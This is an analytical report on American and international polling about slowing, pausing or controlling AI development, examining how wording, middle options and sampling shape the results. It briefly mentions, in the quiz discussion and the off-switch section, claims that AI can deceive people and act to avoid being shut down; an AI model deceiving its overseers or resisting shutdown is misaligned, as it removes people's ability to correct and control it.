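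Differences between men and women are more consistent. Men were less cautious than women in both Fox polls. The Future of Life Institute classed 16% of adults as "bought in" on superhuman AI, meaning that they wanted it developed either through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Men made up 66% of this group, and 22% of its members worked in technology. The group was also younger and more Republican than average, and more likely to live in a big city. Black adults were overrepresented in it, which fits with Fox's finding that nonwhite voters worried less about the pace. In the Harris poll, Millennials were the least cautious generation, although 63% of them still wanted companies to go slowly.

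In the institute's survey, people who described themselves as having advanced or expert knowledge of AI were unusually open to unrestricted development, with 46% supporting it. But people who scored high on the survey's quiz about AI were more likely than low scorers to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79% compared with 48%).

The quiz partly measured worry about AI as well as knowledge. The questions were about what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to get those questions right. The results therefore don't establish that real knowledge makes people cautious while imagined knowledge makes them reckless.

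### Five surveys and the middle option

Many survey questions offer a middle answer, such as "about equal" or "neither". Pollsters who leave it out force people with mixed feelings to pick a side, and those people don't necessarily divide evenly.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked for general views of AI in different ways. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% said equally both. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good.

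The two polls found almost the same negative share, but Quinnipiac's positive share was nearly four times Pew's. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost six to one in Pew's poll and by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. If the two questions had measured the same thing, the gap would mean that most people in Pew's middle group leaned toward optimism and would have said so if pressed to choose.

The two questions don't measure quite the same thing. Someone can expect a new medicine to do more good than harm and still feel as nervous as excited about taking it. The comparison therefore can't show exactly how many people changed their answer because of the middle option. But it does show that a headline such as "Americans are six times as likely to be concerned as excited" depends as much on the answers offered as on what Americans think.

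In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, even though the questions differed. Gallup and Pew each found that only 9% had a positive view. In the Ipsos survey, which let people choose how strongly they felt, 17% considered AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. The surveys ran at different times between March and October 2026, and four organizations besides Pew designed them, so a shared quirk of wording is unlikely to explain the result.

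Questions about pace show a similar effect. The Harris poll had no option for people who were happy with the current speed; 77% chose slow development and 23% chose fast. Fox asked people to choose between care and staying ahead of China, and they split about 80 to 20. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow". Both sides look bigger in the Harris and Fox polls because people who thought the pace was about right had to choose one.

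A "don't know" option matters for the same reason. YouGov's poll in early May didn't have one, but its poll at the end of the month did. Between the two, the share saying "too fast" fell by six points, "right pace" by five and "too slowly" by one, which together equal the 12% who said they didn't know. The simplest reading is that about one American in eight had no view on the pace of AI, and that without a "don't know" option these people split almost evenly between "too fast" and "right pace". The two polls also had different respondents and different wording, so they make this reading plausible but don't prove it.

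### Agreeable respondents, question order and sponsors

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, either out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 71% of people said they supported government regulation that slows AI development, but when the question asked about opposition instead, 37% said they were opposed. If 37% really oppose such regulation, at most 63% can support it, so at least eight points of the apparent support came from the question's wording or from chance. The true number of points is probably larger, since some people have no view either way.

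At the end of May 2026, The Economist and YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed with several statements adapted from public figures, without naming those figures. Some 54% agreed that AI would change jobs as earlier tools had done, letting people do more and achieve things in new ways. But only 17% of the same respondents expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely positive, while 41% expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

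People don't agree with every statement they are shown. Another statement, adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, was that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. Only 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. Respondents with no settled view may go along with a mild, pleasant statement, but most people won't agree with an extreme one.

The order of questions matters because each question can change what people have in mind when they reach the next. In its first May poll, YouGov asked about the pace of AI straight after questions about immigration and affirmative action. In the later poll, it first asked whether AI could think and reason better than humans, and 43% said AI was worse. Some of those people may then have found AI's progress less alarming, which could explain part of the six-point fall in "too fast" answers. The two polls can't separate this effect from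 that of the "don't know" option.

The order of the answers can also affect the results, because some people pick the first or last one they notice. Pollsters can easily vary the order between respondents, so that the bias mostly cancels out. AP-NORC reversed the answers for half its sample when it asked about the direction of the country, and Pew Research Center (2026) randomly swaps "more excited" and "more concerned" while keeping the middle answer last. The order of the questions is harder to correct for, since a pollster has to ask something first.

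A sponsor can influence a poll without dishonesty by choosing what to ask and what to tell people beforehand. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, described the merits of superhuman AI in fairly balanced terms, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". But it also told respondents that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People who had never heard this may well have become more cautious before answering.

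The answer options also made it easy to support waiting until the technology was safe, since none of them involved giving up a cure for cancer or a lead over China. AIPI's 2024 poll was similarly slanted. Voters had to choose between a "careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, and moving as fast as possible to be first. Those who wanted to keep dangerous tools from terrorists but otherwise go full speed had no suitable answer. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach.

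The public's caution also appears in polls by organizations that don't campaign on AI. AP-NORC and Pew both found that nearly two-thirds of Americans said AI was moving too fast. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, was also measured in interpreting its polling, telling TIME that people did not see stopping AI as an option and overwhelmingly wanted a third way, with development continuing behind guardrails.

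### Who ends up in the sample

In September, the science news site Live Science asked readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which it surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control. Its article *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reported that, of 1,787 readers who answered, 46% thought we must stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks.

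The respondents selected themselves by visiting a science site, noticing a poll about AI ending human control and caring enough to vote. There were nearly as many of them as in a good national poll, but the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about 2.3 points, doesn't apply here.

Suppose that only 20% of Live Science's readers wanted AI stopped, but that they were 3.4 times as likely to vote in the poll as the other readers. For every 100 readers, the 20 who wanted a stop would count as 68 and the rest as 80, so the poll would show 46% for stopping AI. With a million readers and the same difference in turnout, the result would still be 46%, but it would look more trustworthy.

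Opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, fall somewhere between a reader poll and a random sample. Pollsters pick panel members to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education, then weight the answers to correct the remaining differences. YouGov uses such a panel for its Economist polls, according to its methodology. AIPI also draws on web panels, and its June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters weighted people differently depending on whether they passed attention checks, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a taste for new technology among people who enjoy answering questions online.

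Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison because careless or joking respondents can make a rare opinion look common. In his example, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed. Opt-in polls are therefore least reliable for small groups and extreme views.

The opt-in results on the pace of AI seem reasonably sound, because two very different methods gave almost the same answer within four months. YouGov, which offered a "don't know" option, found 65% saying "too fast", 22% "about right" and 1% "too slowly". Pew, which offered "not sure", found 63%, 19% and 2%. This agreement is better evidence of accuracy than either poll's margin of error, but it supports only the national totals, not the figures for each age group.

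### Asking about a pause in other words

In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, YouGov asked Americans about a pause on some kinds of AI development. Depending on the wording, 58% to 61% were in favor and 19% to 23% against. The research organization Rethink Priorities thought the questions might have steered people toward saying yes, so it ran its own version with 2,444 adults from an online panel and adjusted the results to match the US population.

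One of YouGov's wordings said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. The researchers changed this to "some" technology leaders and added a short account of why other technology leaders disagreed. With this wording, 51% of respondents were in support, 25% were opposed, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, and did so in every group the researchers examined. Women and the oldest respondents were the most favorable, and support did not clearly differ by party.

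Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. It may partly explain it, but one of YouGov's three wordings also included the case against a pause, and 60% still favored one. The panels and answer options also differed. A second comparison suggests how much such differences can matter. When Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favor and 41% against.

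The biggest discrepancy concerned whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. In the Rethink Priorities poll, taken within a few months of Monmouth's, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. The design of the questions may explain the difference. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of hostile robots, and Rethink Priorities offered more levels of good and harm to choose from.

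You would expect results this unstable if many people had no opinion before they were polled. Survey researchers call an answer made up on the spot a *pseudo-opinion*. Rethink Priorities warned that AI policy was complicated and probably new to most of its respondents, and that more work was needed to find out whether such polls measured real attitudes.

In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that 31% of Americans had still read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Among independents, the figure was 46%, including 21% who had heard nothing. A poll that asks everyone about superintelligence will record answers even from many people who have heard little or nothing about AI.

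Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey probably judged each approach to advanced AI separately and were inclined to say yes. They could support as many approaches as they liked. Among those with low scores on the quiz, the most popular were heavily regulated development and an immediate pause until developers prove safety, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Lack of knowledge can't be the only reason for such combinations, because people who worked in AI or machine learning answered similarly. Heavy regulation was their favorite approach, and 52% supported unrestricted development.

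A pseudo-opinion can still reflect a real attitude. Someone who has never thought about AI policy may have a general feeling that powerful new technology needs watching, and a pause fits that feeling better than a race does. But their answer can change when they hear about the downsides of a pause, about rivals, or about the same policy in different words, so it is a poor guide to what they would accept in practice.

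Feelings about AI can also be sincere but weak. In the same 2023 poll, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Rethink Priorities criticized an earlier question about how "concerned" people were that AI might end the human race, because some respondents would answer based on how likely they thought this was and others based on how terrible it would be. The same problem affects Quinnipiac's September 2026 finding that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser took this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. Many probably do, but the question didn't measure how likely they thought it was.

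### "Too fast" is not a vote for a pause

Pointer's article on the AP-NORC poll reported that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but they had told the pollsters that AI was developing too fast. People can think this without supporting a policy to slow it, just as a parent may feel that children grow up too fast without wanting anyone to do something about it.

People who dislike the pace of AI have many different remedies in mind. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver, for *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published in the Los Angeles Times. His main fear was that self-driving trucks would take truckers' jobs. A law protecting drivers might satisfy him, even if companies kept training frontier models as quickly as ever. About eight in ten adults in the poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high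 priority. About half wanted the same for promoting innovation, which is hard to combine with a general halt.

Not every supporter of a pause thinks AI is moving too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause but only 49% called the pace too fast, so at least 20% of respondents must have supported a pause without saying that the pace was too fast. Some may have been unsure about the pace and thought a pause would do no harm. Others may have been inclined to agree with survey statements in general.

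Even when people support a pause, it is unclear which policy they want. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by strict rules, or they may have been happy with anything that sounded careful. A government could claim to be following their wishes whether it imposed heavy regulation without a pause or halted development altogether.

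Few Americans want AI to go faster, and this is the finding that depends least on how questions are worded. Between 1% and 8% called the pace too slow in every poll that asked. Even when speed was presented as a way to stay ahead of China, only about two in ten voters chose it. More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys that Roser compared. In every 2026 poll, a majority called the pace too fast, whether or not "don't know" was an option.

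More people supported a pause than opposed it in all these surveys as well, but the size of the majority is much less certain. Support ranged from 51% with the most neutral wording to 69% in AIMS, and a slightly less favorable question could have pushed the lowest figure below half.

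## Do people want AI stopped, or the power to stop it, and at what cost?

Most Americans who are unhappy with the pace of AI want it slowed, and few want it stopped permanently. Many of the same people also want the United States to stay ahead of China. Nearly everyone supports an off switch when a pollster suggests one.

### Slower, but not stopped

YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that very few wanted AI stopped completely and that the most common preference was to slow it down. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. An even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, and many thought other countries might do so, according to CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms*.

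On balance, respondents expected AI to create more problems than it solves. They tended not to trust AI companies to manage it responsibly alone and wanted companies and government to share the job. More of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. Age and party made little difference, but people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. In a May CBS News poll (2026), 65% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A delay that lasted only until engineers had made AI safe would do little for someone whose main worry is unemployment.

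Quinnipiac University asked Americans about powerful AI systems in September 2026, and the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad reported the results in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. About 30% wanted development paused until the systems' safety could be assessed, and 47% wanted it slowed for the same reason. Another 14% preferred the current pace, and 5% wanted to speed up.

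Three in ten is more than "very few", but a pause is milder than a complete stop. Stopping AI completely could mean giving up the chatbots people already use, while a pause on powerful systems would be temporary and leave those chatbots available.

Support for a temporary halt varies even more with the alternative offered. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 1,509 adults could favor or oppose a pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies, including a bar on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute calls this bar "an outright ban", although it too is temporary.

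| Alternative to a temporary halt | Chose the halt | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing it (Verasight) | 67% | 16% |
| No regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| Slowing down, the current pace or speeding up (Quinnipiac) | 30% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |

The polls differ in other ways, but the institute also ran a more controlled test on local data centers that worded the ban identically each time. The ban was chosen by 57% of voters when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and by 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, including safety requirements and retraining for workers.

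So perhaps four voters in ten would support a halt if the only alternative were no rules, but would stop supporting it if they were offered rules instead. A politician who let the public choose only between racing and stopping would seem to have a mandate for stopping, but would lose most of that support when a rival proposed safety standards.

### Slower than today and faster than China

Most respondents in the September CBS poll thought that the United States needs AI to be competitive and must develop it faster than China. But many people who want to compete with China also want AI development paused or slowed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted development paused or slowed and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. These add up to 146%, so at least 46% of respondents must have held both views.

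The two wishes can fit together because a country that is far enough ahead can slow down and still be ahead. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead of China's and both advance at the same rate. If the Americans work at half speed for a year, their lead shrinks to six months. They can't do this for long, though, and it wouldn't satisfy people who want American models to improve faster than China's, rather than just stay ahead.

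This option also doesn't work for people who think China is already ahead, because the United States could then slow down and still take the lead only if China slowed down more. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans thought China was ahead in AI as thought the United States was, although many weren't sure.

An agreement could bring that about, or at least keep the gap from widening. On television two days after the CBS poll ended, Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, called for a US–China agreement to ban recursive self-improvement. Inspectors would check whether data centers were training models or only running them. He compared this to arms control (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 20, 2026*, 2026). He had also written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies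 about slowing down, and none had replied.

Voters support international coordination on AI only moderately. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on standards and 26% opposed it. An agreement with China might well get less support.

People may also want different kinds of AI to move at different speeds. Someone can consistently want America to lead in drug discovery and factory robots but hold back on systems that might escape human control. If both questions just say "AI", a pollster can't tell this person from someone who is confused.

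But if China refused to slow down and the American lead was small, people would have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead. Support for competing seems broad but not very strong. Quinnipiac found that 69% considered competition with China important, but only 43% told Pew that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Similarly, in an AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times, slightly under half called competition with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% put safety before staying ahead in innovation.

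The Fox News poll from December 2025 came closest to making voters choose between careful development and keeping America's lead, and about 80% picked careful development over speed. But the question did not say that America would lose its lead by being careful, so the 80% may include many people who assumed it would stay ahead anyway and would change their minds if they thought it wouldn't.

### An off switch, but what kind?

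In the institute's most lopsided result, 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, but only 74% among voters aged 18 to 34.

The survey ran on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The institute favors caution about AI, though its report on the survey doesn't endorse a policy and describes the questions as balanced. In 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions, and the results were similar. This is reassuring about the people the institute recruits, but it doesn't help detect slanted questions, because YouGov used the same wording.

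Voters supported the monitoring and legal powers that, along with an off switch, are required to be able to delay AI. They preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, 65% to 22%. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

Support for an off switch is much higher than support for stopping AI now. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 52% wanted a guaranteed off switch and also preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban (86% + 66% − 100%). This overlap is the clearest evidence in these polls that a large group wants the power to stop AI but doesn't want to use it yet.

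It is much less clear what power they had in mind. The AI Policy Institute did not specify a mechanism and lists several that would count. A government could control access to the chips used to train and run frontier models. A company could cut off customers' access to a model it had already released. Someone could also shut off a data center's electricity. Of these, only controlling chips would do much to delay the next generation of AI.

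The off-switch question also made it easy to agree. On most policies, the institute made voters choose between an option and its strongest rival, but here it asked only whether they agreed, so they didn't have to consider that a president might misuse the switch or a hacker might gain access to it. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so 86% probably overestimates the support that would remain after voters heard opposing arguments. But only 6% were opposed, so those arguments would have to be very persuasive to turn a majority against the switch.

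The word "guaranteed" causes a subtler problem. Researchers have treated reliable shutdown as an open problem for years. If a law required a guarantee before anyone could build a more powerful system, and nobody could supply one, the law would amount to a moratorium. But a guaranteed off switch sounds like a modest precaution to someone who imagines pulling a plug. A Future of Life Institute survey (2025) found that just under half of Americans could correctly judge whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

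When the institute asked voters directly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, only 21% chose the ban. Part of the reason may be that "smarter than humans" sounds further off than "more powerful than today's". Many voters may also have thought the standards would achieve the same thing as a ban, because they included guardrails to keep AI from evading human control.

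The institute says that support for oversight holds up when the wording changes. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and in each, supporters outnumbered the other side by at least five to two. But the questions differed in substance as well as wording. One was about testing models for threats to national security, another about a formal review like the one for new drugs, and another about whether government or companies should lead on standards. The results are good evidence that voters want some binding oversight, but weaker evidence of how easily wording could shift support for any one of these policies. Support for a ban shifted a great deal with wording.

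### What would people give up for a delay?

Most people in the September CBS poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and CBS News gives this as one reason so few wanted AI stopped. If the respondents are right, a long delay would mean some patients die before the medical breakthroughs arrive.

Americans are less hopeful about AI in health care generally. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care, while 43% expected the reverse. The two findings are compatible, since someone can expect AI to discover new drugs and still worry about it handling their insurance claims. CBS News found in May that 71% thought AI companies were aiming for scientific and medical advances, though respondents may not expect the companies to succeed.

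In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, about as many people saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction (33%) as saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier (34%), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. While 57% considered AI bad for society, 50% considered it good for them personally. Many people who want AI slowed therefore have something to lose if future versions arrive late.

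Pollsters sometimes mention such losses but don't say how large they would be. A Harris poll reported by The Daily Beast asked about getting AI right "even if it means slower progress". Quinnipiac found 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards. The AI Policy Institute listed slower innovation among the downsides in its questions. Respondents could take "slower" to mean a delay of three weeks or thirty years. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. Neither answer involved giving anything up.

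None of these polls measures how much delay people would accept for how much safety. A *conjoint experiment* could. In this kind of survey, respondents choose between two plans whose features the researchers vary at random. For AI, the features might be these:

- how long developers must wait before training more powerful models
- the chance of a catastrophe under the plan
- how many years later new cancer treatments arrive
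- how much income an average household loses each year
- whether China waits too

After enough choices, the researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Suppose that lowering the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point makes people 6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan, and each extra year without the new treatments makes them 2 percentage points less likely. On average, they would be treating a one-point reduction in risk as worth three years of waiting. In the option-value model, this would show how large people think the losses from waiting are, compared with the danger that waiting might avert.

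The last feature would help with the puzzle about China. If a five-year wait were popular when China also waited and unpopular when it didn't, most of the apparent support for delay would be support for an agreement.

A simpler version would ask everyone about the same pause but tell random groups that it would delay a cure for Alzheimer's disease by one, five or twenty years. Comparing support across the groups would show how much the length of the delay matters to people. Researchers could test Haggstrom's guess in a similar way, by asking people whether they would accept various levels of risk to humanity in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

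The answers would still need careful interpretation, because people are bad at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk and no respondent loses a treatment by ticking a box. Someone whose mother has Alzheimer's would probably answer differently from someone whose family is healthy, so the average could hide strong disagreement.

### Extinction and long reflection

The case for waiting is strongest when a mistake would be permanent, but people don't always give permanence much weight. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst, so the more interesting question is whether the difference between the first and second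 outcomes is greater than the difference between the second and third.

Parfit thought the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was a greater loss than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Only about 23% of participants agreed when asked the plain version of the question. Most of the rest thought the first 80% was the greater loss, which makes sense if you are counting deaths.

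Responses depended on how the scenario was described. About 47% found extinction uniquely bad when it happened through sterilization, with nobody dying early. The share was about 50% when the researchers emphasized the long-term consequences, and about 77% when they said that survivors would go on to build a far better world. For zebras, 44% found extinction uniquely bad, nearly twice the share for humans in the plain version. People seem to care about the loss of a future, but to give it less weight when they are also thinking about billions of deaths.

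Most participants still wanted extinction prevented. Their caution about AI may come only from concern for the people it could kill. If so, an argument about trillions of descendants would add little unless people were also told what future those descendants might have. The result for the better world is a problem for anyone who promotes fast AI by promising a utopia, because the same promise may make people more afraid of losing it forever.

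People's ranking of catastrophes also doesn't show whether they would agree to wait. The closest evidence on reflection is a 2023 survey in which Eric Landgrebe, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn asked 1,000 US participants which values should guide smarter-than-human assistants, government advisers and robots. Participants least liked the arrangement that the researchers regard as the current default. They seemed to prefer instructions that gave the AI the most discretion, and the researchers concluded that people might accept AI that follows a "reflection procedure", a process for arriving at better values.

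Related surveys asked about seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debates between well-intentioned experts and thinking for a long time. People seemed warier of leaving decisions to AI when they imagined a world where every decision-maker was an AI. The difference may be due to that scenario or just noise.

MacAskill's long reflection would leave the final moral judgments to people, so preferring AI that makes its own decisions isn't clearly support for his idea. That preference also doesn't imply a willingness to wait, because an AI system might finish reflecting within hours.

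## How do attitudes differ between countries?

Americans are among the most wary of AI, while people in China, Vietnam and India are among the most hopeful. But large international surveys mostly measure feelings and expectations about AI, and rarely views on how fast companies should develop it. A country's optimism is weak evidence of what its people think about delay, because someone who loves AI products may still want developers to hold back on superintelligence.

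### Hope, curiosity and who gets asked

In the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, an annual survey of 32 countries, 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 77% in Indonesia thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. The Oxford researcher Carl Benedikt Frey cites these figures in The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance*. The shares were similarly low in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and about half in Japan. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that across all the countries, nearly as many people were nervous about AI as were excited, and many were both.

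The Asian figures may overstate national enthusiasm because Ipsos interviews people mostly online, and its respondents in China, India and Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. If a sample represents only 60% of a country's adults, and 77% of that group see more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure could be anywhere from 46% to 86%, depending on the views of the other 40%. Many of those other adults may have no view. In the typical middle-income country, 28% of adults have heard nothing about AI, compared with 9% in the typical high-income country, according to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026).

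Gallup is running a study with Microsoft that will cover 140 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) found that optimism outweighed concern across the first 37. Gallup asked people who had heard of AI whether it would help or harm people in their country and whether it would improve their own daily lives. In China, 93% gave hopeful answers to both questions, as did 91% in Vietnam, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Only 36% of Americans expected AI to help their country, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*.

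Excluding people who haven't heard of AI makes sense, but it can leave very few respondents. In Malawi, only 12% knew that AI existed, so a sample of 1,000 would include about 120 people who could answer, with a margin of error of about nine points at best. Experience with AI also varies, so a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, as Gallup's Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

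Gallup also asked about emotions, and on average 72% of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41% felt worried, sad or angry, according to Cave in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in all 37 countries except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. But much of the positive feeling was curiosity, which people can also feel about things they consider dangerous. In the median country, 64% were curious, 39% were happy and 34% were excited.

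People seem much less enthusiastic in Pew's surveys, because its question lets them say they are equally concerned and excited. In 2026, the median share who were more excited than concerned was 14% in high-income countries and 13% in middle-income ones. A year earlier, no more than three in ten people were mainly excited in any country surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025). Indonesians may well be both positive and cautious. They are very positive about AI products in the Ipsos survey, but were also the most likely to call themselves "cautious" in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, at 34%.

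### The worried West

Seven of the eight countries most worried about AI in Gallup's ranking were wealthy and Western. Among people who had heard of AI, 74% were worried in the United States, 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in Britain, 61% in New Zealand, 60% in Ireland and 57% in Malta. Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because people in these countries also use AI a lot.

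Diego-Rosell did not yet have results from Germany or France when *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) covered the study. A poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries partly fills the gap. People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany, according to GZERO Media (2026). Nigerians were the most optimistic.

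Gallup's data don't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. Singapore, China and Israel all have a larger share of daily users than the United States, and people there are hopeful about AI. Within almost every country, the heaviest users are the least worried. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never tried AI. Experience may reassure people, or people who already trust AI may use it more, but the data don't show which.

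Differences in AI use can't explain much of the gap in worry between countries. Among Americans who use AI daily, 68% were worried, compared with 67% of Dutch people overall. If every American used AI daily and felt as today's daily users do, the United States would still be at the top of the ranking.

### Slowing, pausing and banning AI outside the United States

Britain has some of the most direct polling on delay outside the United States, but organizations with a stake in the answer paid for much of it. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reports a survey from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank wary of heavy regulation. On the opposite side, ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, published *2025 Poll Results* (2025). YouGov interviewed 2,344 adults for that poll, and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll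 Shows* gives more of the results. Later that year, 1,928 adults answered questions on regulation for Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. The Australian evidence comes from *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) by Safe AI Campaign, which also campaigns for stricter rules.

| Survey | What people were choosing or judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2024 (ITIF) | Moving responsibly at the expense of speed, or moving fast to stay at the frontier | 43% responsibly, 39% fast |
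| Britain, early 2025 (ControlAI) | Halting the quick development of superintelligence | 73% in favor |
| Britain, early 2025 (Slashdot) | Banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favor |
| Britain, late 2025 (Global Government Forum) | Putting safety before speed when rolling out AI products | 89% agreed |
| Australia, February 2026 (Safe AI Campaign) | Whether AI is moving too fast | Almost two-thirds said yes |

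The two results from early 2025 differ by 13 points, perhaps because "halting the quick development" of something could mean stopping it or only slowing it. A ban is clearer, and 60% is still a majority. The 89% is less relevant to delay, since a company can hold back a product for safety checks while it trains the next model.

The nearly even split in the 2024 British poll contrasts with the Fox News poll, in which about 80% of American voters chose careful development. Unlike Fox's question, the British one stated the downside of caution. This hints, but only weakly, that support for caution drops when people have to give something up, because the polls also differed in year, country and sponsor.

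British people also distinguish between superintelligence and AI in general. In 2024, only 21% thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and 40% hadn't known leading labs were trying to, according to the Center for Data Innovation (2024). Yet a ban on new AI research was the only policy in the survey that more people considered bad than good. These views are consistent, because a ban on all new AI research would also stop work on tools for reading cancer scans.

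More neutral pollsters also find the British wary. In June 2026, the ONS, the national statistics office, found that 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse, and 43% saw an equal balance. In Australia, the campaign's result on pace is close to Pew Research Center's finding in the same month that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But the campaign's summary wrongly claimed that most Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits, when the figure was 46%.

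The evidence is much thinner for China, India, Japan and most of the European Union. The Ipsos and Gallup results cover benefits and feelings, not whether people there would slow, pause or prohibit advanced AI. Academic research hasn't filled this gap. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes toward AI, of which 28% covered the United States, 8% China, and 6% each India and Japan. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

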